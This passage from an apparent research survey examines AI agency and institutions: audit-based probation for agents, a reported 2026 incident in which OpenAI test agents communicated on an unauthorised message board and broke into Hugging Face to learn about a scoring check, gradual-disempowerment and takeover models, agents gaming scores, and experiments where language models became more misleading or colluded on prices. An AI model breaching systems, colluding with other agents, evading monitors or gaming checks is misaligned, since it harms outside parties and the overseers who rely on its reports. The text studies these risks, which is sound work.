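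Probation can provide evidence that an agent rarely misbehaves. Suppose an auditor checks n of an agent's actions at random and finds nothing wrong. If the agent misbehaves in a fraction p of its actions, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to about 5% when p is 3/n. So 300 clean checks are fairly good evidence that the agent misbehaves less than 1% of the time, and 3,000 clean checks lower that to 0.1%. An agent could build up such a record in an afternoon, while an official might need years. However, an agent that takes a million actions a day and misbehaves in 0.1% of them still misbehaves 1,000 times a day.

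The calculation also assumes that the agent's later work resembles the work the auditor checked, and that the agent behaves no better when it expects a check. Officials can also behave better when they expect a check, but they have a salary and a pension to lose. Because all copies of a model share the same weaknesses, promoting a model with a thousand copies is like promoting a thousand officials, each with different weaknesses, on the record of one.

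OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was testing them. OpenAI could have audited the agents with monitors that read their written reasoning, but it wasn't running those monitors during the tests. According to the public account summarised in MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), they would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Because these agents could already do damage while being tested, Danzig's scheme would need to start during testing.

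### Older monsters

Software engineers sometimes draw a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless creature from a horror novel by H. P. Lovecraft, wearing a human mask with a smiley face attached. The creature stands for the raw model, the mask for the training that makes it sound like a person, and the smiley face for the further training that discourages offensive or dangerous answers. The drawing is also a warning, because Lovecraft's shoggoths were servants who rebelled against their makers.

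In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, published in the Economist, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023) replied that people have lived among shoggoths for centuries, in the form of markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy. Each of these condenses the knowledge of millions of people into something usable, and each can look monstrous to anyone who loses a job or gets trapped in an official procedure. A language model also condenses what people have written into something usable.

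Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, a longer version of the essay, insists that none of these systems is intelligent or "capable of making choices on their own behalf". He writes that people who describe markets as artificial intelligences make the same mistake as people who think language models are intelligent. He compares this mistake to seeing a spirit at work in a Ouija board, whose pointer seems to have a will of its own because several people are pushing it. He and Shalizi therefore put markets and AI in one family but reject the claim that capitalism is an intelligence.

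They do accept that these systems have tendencies that nobody in particular wants. In a 2010 essay, which Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* quotes at length, Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies have "an implacable drive" to expand. He apologised for the word "drive" but thought "agenda" and "purpose" would be worse. His description is close to the idea of selection pressure, but it doesn't explain the tendency. Alchian's filter could explain why expanding firms come to dominate a market. It explains less well why a tax office would expand, because a tax office has no rivals to put it out of business.

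### Lossy but useful

The psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans joined them to write *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. The article calls large models cultural technologies because, like writing and print, they give people access to what others have learned. It also calls them social technologies because, like markets and bureaucracies, they reorganise that information in ways that help people coordinate. Markets, bureaucracies and large models all work by producing summaries that are useful but lossy, which the article defines as "incomplete, selective, and uninvertible". Uninvertible means that nobody can work back from the summary to the facts behind it.

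A price is the simplest example. A maker of car batteries needs to know only what lithium costs, not how anyone mines it. But no one can work out the size of a market from the price alone. In the earlier example of Lange's rule, buyers wanted 100 − 2p tonnes and sellers offered 3p, so the price settled at 20 and 60 tonnes changed hands. If buyers wanted 50 − p and sellers offered 1.5p, the price would also be 20, but only 30 tonnes would change hands.

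A form loses information in a similar way. Suppose a disability benefit form asks whether the applicant can walk fifty metres, and one applicant can do so on four days out of five. If she ticks "yes", an official can compare her with thousands of other applicants in seconds, which would be impossible if everyone sent in a diary. But her record is then the same as that of someone who can walk all day.

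The Science article uses a cover letter for a job application as its example of a model's output. Someone who asks a chatbot for one is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants and on the workers who rated the model's answers. The letter will probably follow the conventions very well but leave out whatever is unusual about this applicant, unless she asks for it. In this case the loss is partly reversible, since researchers with access to both the model and its training text can trace some of an output's sources.

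Farrell and Shalizi returned to the subject in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay published by Columbia University's Knight Institute in May 2026. It adds that what a summary leaves out can shift money and power from one group to another. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose the top grade allowed up to 3% dirt and sold for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sold for 80 cents. The owner of a grain elevator could buy 100 bushels with 1% dirt for $100 and 100 bushels with 5% dirt for $80. Mixed together, they would contain exactly 3% dirt, so he could sell all 200 bushels for $200 and make $20 from the grading scheme alone. The farmer with the cleaner grain would earn nothing extra for it. Farmers suspected they were being robbed, but found it hard to campaign against something that looked so technical.

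The consequences of a bad summary can be far worse. In Maoist China, provincial statistics exaggerated the harvests, so the central authorities took grain that people needed, and more than 30 million starved. Classing AI with bureaucracies is therefore no reason for complacency, because bad summaries can lead to millions of deaths even if the system that produces them has no goals of its own.

### What they deny about large models

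Farrell and Shalizi mainly deny that large models are on their way to becoming agents. The Knight Institute essay calls it a "category error" to regard them as early versions of "self-motivated agents", and the Science article says that making the same kind of model larger won't turn it into an agent. Neither text denies that large models could transform society, and Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why some other artificial system couldn't become an agent one day. They expect an agent to perceive a changing world and act on it, revise its beliefs as evidence comes in, and devise new goals.

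The resemblance to bureaucracies can't establish this denial by itself. On List's account, plenty of bureaucracies are agents themselves. The argument has to come from how language models work, and Shalizi makes it most bluntly. A language model estimates

P(next word | text so far),

the probability of each possible next word given everything before it. It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. Telling the model that it is an agent only changes the text on the right of the bar, so the model produces the kind of writing that tends to follow such a description. On this view it has no beliefs or desires, and doesn't even have a goal in the way that a thermostat does. Worrying that it will run out of control makes about as much sense, he writes, as having nightmares about a library's card catalogue going feral.

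This is a good description of a model that has only learned to imitate text. But developers also train models by rewarding them for completing tasks, and they learn whatever earns the reward, whether or not a person would have written it. Shalizi says in a footnote that training on human ratings deliberately moves a model away from the patterns in its original text, but he doesn't discuss what this means for agency.

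Developers also build agents by putting a model in a loop. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, the result goes into the text, and the model continues. A later Farrell essay in Programmable Mutter, *Large Language Models As The Tales That Are Sung*, says that language models "speak only when prompted". In the loop, however, a person may write one prompt and the system then supplies its own for hours. Similarly, an office that carries out a rulebook might be an agent even though the rulebook itself isn't.

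### The agents of July 2026

The Hugging Face break-in is the hardest case for this view. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to MINT Research, three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying roughly 1,300 transcripts. They concluded that the agents broke in to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran.

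That detail is strong evidence of agency in List's sense. The agents represented the world, in this case wrongly, had the goal of doing well in the test, and acted on both. It is hard to explain the break-in without mentioning their mistaken belief. The text they produced could be used to predict what they would do next, and Hugging Face had to deal with the result, even if one calls all this the kind of text that follows a description of a hacking contest.

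The Knight Institute essay also says that language models are not optimisers, although optimisers adjust them during training. This is true if an optimiser has to search explicitly for the highest score, but OpenAI's agents clearly qualify under a looser definition that only requires doing better than chance. OpenAI's models had solved 700 of the test's 898 hacking tasks at least once.

The newsletter Contraptions describes two rival readings of the incident. Some people see the beginnings of a machine civilisation, whose members discovered one another and made sacrifices for the group. Security sceptics see an ordinary failure involving badly isolated software, exposed passwords and excessive permissions. The sceptics' explanation is compatible with agency, because weak security explains how the agents gained access but not why they tried to. Both readings are hard to check because the agents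 left more than 70,000 messages and files.

The word "self-motivated" holds up better. OpenAI gave the agents a test, and learning how a test is scored is a natural way to pass it. The findings can be explained without assuming that the agents had a purpose unrelated to the task. But that distinction is little help to people outside OpenAI, just as it was little help to the people of West Virginia that nobody at DuPont wanted to hurt them.

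Farrell and Shalizi kept to their position as models improved. New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025) quotes Farrell restating it five months after the Science article. In March 2026, Shalizi's *Aware of All Internet Traditions* still described generative AI as the retrieval and synthesis of information. The Knight Institute essay followed in May, two months before the break-in. Salvaggio, another critic of the industry, had already written in February 2026, in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, that the "agentic turn" makes it more complicated to think critically about language models.

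One can give up the denial and keep most of the rest. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), which cites the Science article, assumes that AI will become much more powerful and asks whether people will build "the social infrastructure worthy of what it is becoming". Danzig's proposal also works better for agents than for catalogues, because a catalogue cannot be put on probation. Good junior officials ask before doing something unusual, but Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the journalist Ezra Klein's observation that none of OpenAI's agents ever asked a human whether the message board was allowed.

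### Where the predictions differ

People who see large models as agents in the making expect them to seek information, access and freedom from oversight in many unrelated tasks, a pattern called instrumental convergence. *AI 2027*, a forecast by Scott Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, describes companies using AI to speed up AI research until the systems learn to escape human control. On the social-technology view, making language models bigger should not lead to any of this.

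That view leads to predictions that the other side has little reason to make. The first is about unusual cases. Training rewards good performance on average, so if a kind of case makes up one in 10,000 of the examples, mistakes on it barely affect the average. The Knight Institute essay therefore predicts that a government using AI to summarise public comments will learn a lot about common complaints but miss the one letter that describes a new problem. Finding such letters is one of the main reasons to ask for public comments.

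The essay also predicts that people will manipulate the summaries. Chinese leaders have judged provincial officials by economic growth, and the officials responded by manipulating the figures. If the leaders turn to AI-written reports, their subordinates can fill the files with documents that make the AI's summary flattering. More capable models might detect some of this, but the subordinates can use those models too.

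A third prediction is that AI won't settle arguments about what a government agency is for. During the Depression the agency in charge of American public works had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. A model can recommend a balance between the two, but there is no score to show that the balance is right. Farrell and Shalizi conclude with a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be less controllable than critics fear and supporters hope. This bet is too vague to test, but a government could test their expectation about unusual cases by planting a few strange letters among ordinary ones.

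The two sides do predict opposite results on one question, which is whether language models' failures are scattered or consistent. The Knight Institute essay cites research suggesting that language models increasingly become "hot messes" the longer they reason, so their failures should be scattered. An agent with a wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time. Suppose the right answer to a task is 10. One system's answers average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, while another system answers 13 every time. The average squared error is the square of the average miss plus the variance, which is 0 + 9 for the first system and 9 + 0 for the second. The two systems score equally badly, although only the second consistently misses in one direction.

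The 700 agents that joined one attack were reading each other's messages, so they don't count as 700 separate cases, even though the attack looks at first like the second pattern. A better test would give the same task to isolated agents and count how many tried to break in.

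## What happens when AI replaces the people inside institutions (2025–2026)

AI agents can weaken people's influence even without misbehaving. Suppose a company replaces its staff with agents that do exactly what it wants. Nobody inside is left to refuse a bad order, and the company no longer has to offer wages and conditions that people will accept. Companies and governments have treated people tolerably well partly because they needed them as workers, buyers, taxpayers and soldiers. Because this need wasn't designed as a safeguard, no one is responsible for replacing it if automation removes it.

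### Economies that run without people

Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) describes where this might end. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. At the end of the chain, a mother buys a car to take her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the money for something else.

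The company then replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm, and each change makes it more profitable. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could keep growing without serving anybody.

Alexander saw the main objection himself. The first companies have to sell to people, the next ones to companies that sell to people, and so on, so every chain of sales should end with a human customer, and every chain of ownership with human shareholders. He thought this could fail only by accident. For example, a steel maker that accepts payment in mining robots and a robot maker that accepts payment in steel might go on supplying each other forever. Or a hundred companies might stand between a mine and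 its final customers, each serving the next slightly imperfectly. If each passed on 99% of what the customers wanted, only about 37% would reach the mine (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Alexander doubted this future would happen, since he expected superintelligence to arrive before anyone had time to build such an economy.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch explained how people could lose control without any particular company or machine being responsible. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Critch calls this process robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because different people can play each part. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere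 than to persuade one member.

Critch told several versions of a story about a "production web", a network of automated companies that trade mainly with one another. Software replaces managers first in one version and engineers first in another. In a third, banks automate to keep up, and countries with loose rules attract so much business that stricter countries relax theirs. Every version ends with the companies using up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need. Meanwhile, people receive generous retirement packages and very cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has been harmed.

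These stories show why the remedy might have to be broad. If competition drives the process, as in Alchian's account of selection among firms, then shutting down or aligning one company achieves little. Critch wanted to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve the goals of individual AIs. He chose how the stories end, so they aren't evidence that the ending is likely.

### The economy

Kulveit and colleagues turned this worry into a general argument in January 2025. They distinguish two things that keep large systems working for people. The first is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The second is the systems' dependence on human work and thought. They believe the second matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen an economy that could run without them.

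In the United States, pay for work has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most have it because somebody needs their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other tasks. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave people few tasks to move to.

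Firms have reasons to replace people with AI even if nobody wants the overall result. A rival that lets AI make its decisions can act faster. It takes years to train a human expert, but a firm can copy an AI for the price of the computing power. Employers have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but face few equivalent requirements for AI. Once people expect machines to take over a job, they stop training for it, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

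People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose people control 95% of all spending and AI systems control 5%, and that people's spending grows by 2% a year while the AI systems' spending grows by 10%.

| | Start | After 30 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's spending | 95 | 172 | 312 |
| AI systems' spending | 5 | 87 | 1,522 |
| People's share | 95% | 66% | 17% |

After 60 years people are more than three times richer, but they direct only 17% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. Disempowerment can become absolute for anything in fixed supply. If people and AI systems spend the same fraction of their budgets on land, people's share of the land also falls from 95% to 17%, leaving them less than a fifth of the land they started with, including the land that grows their food.

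The example assumes that AI systems spend money for purposes of their own, or at least for purposes that no person chose. Critics dispute this assumption more than any other.

### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat beliefs, customs and works of art as things that compete to spread. Until now, all of these have needed people in order to spread. Recipes and ways of settling disputes spread because they helped the people who used them, while a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could remove this limit by continuing to spread a harmful belief after its followers are gone.

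Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Some models from other companies could then take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating. The case shows that models can preserve a piece of culture, but it is weaker evidence that culture can continue without people.

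Human culture could also flourish and still lose its influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who have little say in how the surrounding countries develop, even though their artists use modern tools and reach wider audiences than before.

### The state

Governments have needed people to pay taxes, fight wars and staff offices. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about public schooling and wider voting rights, because states wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police who will obey orders. A government that taxed AI companies, relied on autonomous weapons and automated its offices would need its citizens much less. It might also prefer AI officials because, if it could control them, they would not take bribes, build up their own power or object on moral grounds.

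The closest existing cases are rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income. They have less need to tax their citizens, and they can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments answer less to people they don't depend on.

The evidence is mixed. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, although it was already a democracy when it found the oil. Rentier states still need human soldiers and police, so they test only part of the argument.

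### How each change makes the others worse

These systems may not correct each other. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem to the state. Citizens would come to depend on payments from the government, which now depends on their taxes.

They see a similar difficulty with other remedies. A state that protected people from manipulative AI content would gain power over what they could read and say. Giving voters more direct control over the state would expose it more to whatever was shaping their opinions. Companies that had grown rich from AI could spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. All this could happen without any AI plotting against anyone, because each decision can make sense to the person who makes it.

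Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions it makes. They also suggest taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that adopt them will give up growth and may fall behind those that don't. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

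### Would well-behaved AI prevent this?

Some critics point out that institutions already follow instructions better than we would expect of an equally powerful AI. The US Federal Reserve, for example, pursues its goals of maximum employment and stable prices within the law, with occasional mistakes. If an AI had the same powers and behaved as well, many people would say its developers had solved alignment.

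This is a fair point about today's institutions, but the Federal Reserve's officials are people with consciences and reputations, so its good behaviour doesn't show how a central bank run by AI would behave. Automation could also make an institution easier to control in some ways. For example, a government could test a thousand copies of an AI in simulated crises before putting it in charge, which nobody can do with the Federal Reserve.

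Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is the fullest criticism. He argues that the most convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power, rather than nobody. Wages might vanish, but people would still own the companies and receive the income from them. If AIs earned wages, competition from cheap copies could drive those wages down, and governments could tax whatever was left.

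Davidson also doubts that the leaders of the main governments and AI companies would let themselves lose power. They could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

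Jan Kulveit replied in the comments on Davidson's post that formal power can become empty. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Medieval kings could spend the money its forerunners collected, but the present king has almost no say in how tax revenue is used. The nominal owners of an AI-run economy could end up in a similar position. Kulveit also expects a government's AIs to serve the institution rather than the people who head it, because an AI that obeyed only the president would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, which officials and citizens would resist.

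The history of kings supports Kulveit less than he suggests. Another commenter noted that Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before British monarchs accepted a ceremonial role. If human owners lost power that way, it would look more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual drift.

Kulveit also doubted that people could rely on ownership, because they would struggle to keep a share of the whole economy while new technology was transforming it, and because property rights are only as secure as the state that enforces them. Someone replying on his behalf added that, at the time, most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Even shares that anyone may buy don't help people who can't afford them.

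Truthful advice might not be enough either. The fish farmers in *Meditations on Moloch* could all have known why their lake was dirty, and each would still have saved money by switching off his filter. Davidson also considers whether people would want the truth. Customers might prefer AIs that flatter them, and governments might prefer AIs that approve of their policies, so developers might stop selling AIs that give unwelcome warnings. He found this story more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely. Employees would have strong reasons to want honest AI for themselves, and a gradual problem would give very large numbers of AI researchers time to improve alignment.

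Davidson is persuasive about the last few owners and officials, who would have the means and motive to protect themselves. He and Kulveit disagree less about everyone else. Davidson agrees that states could lose their incentive to look after ordinary citizens and that wealth could become far more concentrated. Most people could therefore lose their influence whichever of them is right about the owners and officials.

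Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might run things better by their own standards. This is a good reason not to count every automated decision as a loss. But it matters a great deal whether people could take the decision back if they didn't like the results.

### When a superintelligence would prefer to tax

Thompson assumes a much worse situation, in which a superintelligence doesn't care about people and no government can punish it. In his model, it wants zinc to make paperclips, and people produce the zinc. Buying the zinc is its least attractive option. It can instead seize everything, which yields a large amount S in the first year but only a small amount s in each later year, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing. Or it can tax them and collect a moderate amount T every year.

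Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the machine gives to a gain next year compared with the same gain this year. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5, the machine will tax as long as δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns against designing AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers have proposed as a way to stop them from seeking power or resisting shutdown.

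The same inequality applies if people can flee to a rival superintelligence, where s is small because they take their productive capacity with them. Thompson finds some hope even if the machine has only one chance to take anything. People could produce just enough to live on, leaving nothing worth stealing, until the machine paid them in advance to produce more, which a sufficiently patient machine would do.

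These outcomes are better than extinction, but some are still terrible. Thompson accepts that the machine might enslave people, and argues that it would then give them food, healthcare and education if doing so increased what it could extract from them over time.

The argument for taxing also depends on s being smaller than T. If the machine can run the mines with robots after seizing them, it loses less when people stop working, as the following figures show for the same S and T.

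| Yearly income after seizing everything (s) | Patience needed to prefer taxing (δ) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 28 | 0.97 |
| 30 or more | never prefers taxing |

Once robots produce as much as the tax would bring in, no amount of patience protects people. The machine is then like a ruler with an oil field, who can neglect his subjects because he doesn't need their taxes.

Thompson answers that a superintelligence might be better than people at everything and still have more valuable things to do than mine zinc. It would gain by leaving the mining to people, an idea economists call comparative advantage. But this doesn't guarantee that people's work would pay for the land, food and energy they use. After farmers bought tractors, horses could still pull ploughs, but their work no longer covered the cost of their feed, so farmers stopped keeping most of them.

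### When prices restrain AI agents

Pinter's model concerns less powerful AIs that work for firms and sometimes waste their employers' computing power. An agent uses an amount a for the firm's work and diverts an amount b to raising a score that the owner doesn't care about, for example by gaming a test. The agent values both the firm's profit and the score, so if it diverts anything, it does so until a little more computing power is worth the same to it in either use:

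m × γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Here Y is output, γ measures how much useful computing contributes to it, and m is the share of income firms expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. On the right, ψ is the weight the agent gives the score, and b₀ sets how quickly further diversion loses its appeal.

More diversion makes useful computing scarcer and lowers wages, because firms then want fewer workers. Both effects make the remaining useful computing more profitable, so γY/a rises. Pinter calls this price discipline. But diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that hits every firm, which lowers m but does not change the agent's score.

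In one of Pinter's examples, a disaster would destroy 99% of income, and the same economy can settle at any of three levels of diversion. The other figures follow from his equations.

| Computing power diverted | 3% | 35% | 87% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 83% | 99% |
| Value of extra useful computing without a disaster | 0.205 | 0.282 | 1.02 |
| Share of income that firms expect to keep | 86% | 18% | 2.3% |
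| Expected value of extra useful computing | 0.177 | 0.051 | 0.023 |

Between the first column and the last, useful computing becomes five times as valuable, which would normally draw the agents back to work. But the share of income that firms expect to keep falls by a much larger factor. Each agent has good reason to divert little if it expects little diversion, and a lot if it expects a lot. The middle level is unstable because a small error in expectations moves the agents away from it. If the chance of disaster were fixed, only one level of diversion would be possible.

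Pinter also calculated the effect of AI taking over more tasks from people by cutting the share that need human labour from 65% to 55% while keeping computing power fixed. Output rose by about 5%, wages fell by about 11%, and diversion fell from 11.4% of computing power to 6.6%. Falling wages do less to restrain agents when firms rely less on workers, but this was outweighed by the higher value of useful computing, which now performed more of the tasks. Automation therefore doesn't necessarily make agents less obedient, although firms might respond by installing more AI, which could cancel the improvement.

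In the version with one industry, firms buy too much AI because each ignores the risk its AI adds for the others. A small coordinated cut in AI would leave people better off, and so would shifting a little money from extra AI to checking what the agents do. With two industries, the result can reverse. In one example, more AI in the device industry raises the price of software, so the software firms' agents do more useful work and total diversion falls.

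To get realistic estimates, Pinter asked four language models, from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok families, three times each about an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of computing power, and that the yearly chance of a shared disaster is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The risk of disaster raises the diverted share by at most 0.13 percentage points.

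These figures are opinions from the kind of system whose behaviour is in question, not measurements. Pinter notes that the low diversion is largely an input, because he asked the models how much agents would divert if there were no common risk. Some of the models' less likely scenarios were much worse, and two of the 36 implied disaster probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

The model also assumes that all wages and profits go to people, so it can show agents doing their jobs badly but not people losing control of an economy in which the agents do their jobs well.

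### How much institutions still need people

Thompson is hopeful and Kulveit and colleagues are fearful, but both assume that people are protected because they are needed. Thompson's machine spares people because it depends on what they produce, while the institutions that Kulveit and colleagues describe neglect people once they no longer depend on them. If institutions continue to depend on people, then under both arguments people will keep some protection. If they don't, Thompson's argument for taxing fails, and people have to rely on their votes, their property and the goodwill of whoever controls the machines.

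Pensioners are some evidence for Davidson's view that formal power can outlast economic usefulness. Most of them no longer work and armies don't recruit them, but democracies still spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare. They vote, many own property, and their children would object if the state abandoned them. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet had an economy in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

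The different kinds of dependence may also end at different times. A company may be able to replace an accountant with software long before an army can replace its infantry with robots. The need for human soldiers may be the most important one to keep, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd when votes and strikes have failed. To preserve this restraint, a government would have to keep people in the army even after machines fought better, and hope that its rivals did the same.

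## Experiments with AI agents in markets and teams (2025–2026)

Much of the evidence so far comes from human companies or mathematical models. Researchers can't rerun DuPont's history with each executive deciding alone, but they can run the same AI model alone and in a group. If the model behaves well alone but badly in the group, competition or organisation can cause harm that the model alone does not, whereas if it behaves just as badly alone, the group doesn't explain the behaviour. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 put AI agents into markets and teams, though some are better evidence about the model than about the effects of the group.

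### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

One experiment takes its name from Scott Alexander's essay on Moloch. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. In the sales version, the model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. GPT-4o-mini, playing twenty customers with different personalities, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model to write more like the pitch that most customers preferred. A second training method also taught it to predict what the customers would say about each pitch. In the other settings, the models wrote campaign messages for politicians or social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o then checked the messages for false or misleading claims, with these results for the second method:

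| Setting and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading claims became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to be truthful. In one pitch, a model said that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The paper's most dramatic figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, reflects an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular. With the first training method, Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%,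 but its pitches still won only half the time.

People liked the trained model's work too. They preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Despite its name, the experiment hardly tests a market. Both pitches came from the same model, and a monopolist trying out two advertisements could have used the same training. The experiment is better evidence for Goodhart's law, since the models were trained on approval as a proxy objective and accuracy usually suffered. The training resembles Alchian's filter because it copies whatever won, regardless of why it won. But the customers saw only the pitches, so they could not check a claim or avoid a seller who had lied to them before.

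*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) adds seller reputations and warranties to a simulated online marketplace. With both in place, deception was close to zero, even when the platform raised its fees or the sellers were in debt. During a price war, however, deception was about as common with both protections as with reputations alone. The results partly support Alexander's view that sellers stay honest more easily when they have resources to spare.

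### Sellers that avoid price wars

Economists had been studying simpler pricing programs for years. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, could settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating. Stephanie Assad and colleagues later found that where two German petrol stations were the only local competitors, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it is hard to prosecute because competition law generally requires an agreement.

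Language models can set prices without the long and costly training period that Q-learning programs need. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 sellers set prices for 300 rounds, telling them to maximise long-run profit but not mentioning cooperation. Prices rose well above the competitive level, and with one set of instructions profits came close to a monopolist's. Prices were lower, though still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more. A few of the sellers' notes warned against price wars. When Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a seller's notes with one of these, the seller charged more. They found similar results with the newer GPT-5.2. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models that chose quantities instead of prices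 divided up the products between them, also without instructions to do so.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a version with four sellers, in which each unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each seller earns 0.08 a round at the competitive price and 0.20 at the monopoly price. Sellers are tempted to cheat because one that cuts its price to 1.50 while the others stay at 2.05 earns 0.34. If the others then charge the competitive price forever, it earns 0.08 from the next round on. Thompson's condition for taxing instead of seizing, δ(S − s) ≥ S − T, applies here too, with S = 0.34, T = 0.20 and s = 0.08. The price cut doesn't pay if the seller values next round's profit at 54% or more of this round's.

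Lee tested the cheapest versions of four models, with reasoning turned down as far as possible. Four Claude sellers earned 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers earned none of it, because they raised prices so far that customers left. Although collusion requires a group, its outcome therefore depends heavily on which model the sellers use.

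Mixing the models did not reliably bring prices down. In mixed markets Gemini kept prices high, but DeepSeek and Claude earned more by charging slightly less. If firms switched to whichever model earned the most, they might all end up with DeepSeek, whose sellers collude much less with one another. This selection could help customers, provided the models' behaviour stayed the same.

Other differences between sellers do weaken collusion. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied how far ahead the sellers planned, what they knew and how many there were, using models based on DeepSeek-R1:

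| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient sellers, one with less data | 7% |
| Two patient sellers, one running a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Prices also depend on how a firm sets up its model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that language models kept prices high when they saw their rivals' full price history and set a new price every round. When the models saw only summaries of their own results and revised their prices every 25 or 50 rounds, prices fell towards the competitive level. An inspector who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

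The results of these market experiments are nearly the opposite of Moloch. Alexander's fish farmers ruin their lake because they give in to the temptation to pollute it, whereas the AI sellers resist the temptation to undercut each other, so their customers pay higher prices. Agents that can avoid a price war might also manage to keep a lake clean, so competition between AIs need not erode every kind of restraint, although in these experiments restraint benefited only the sellers.

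### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

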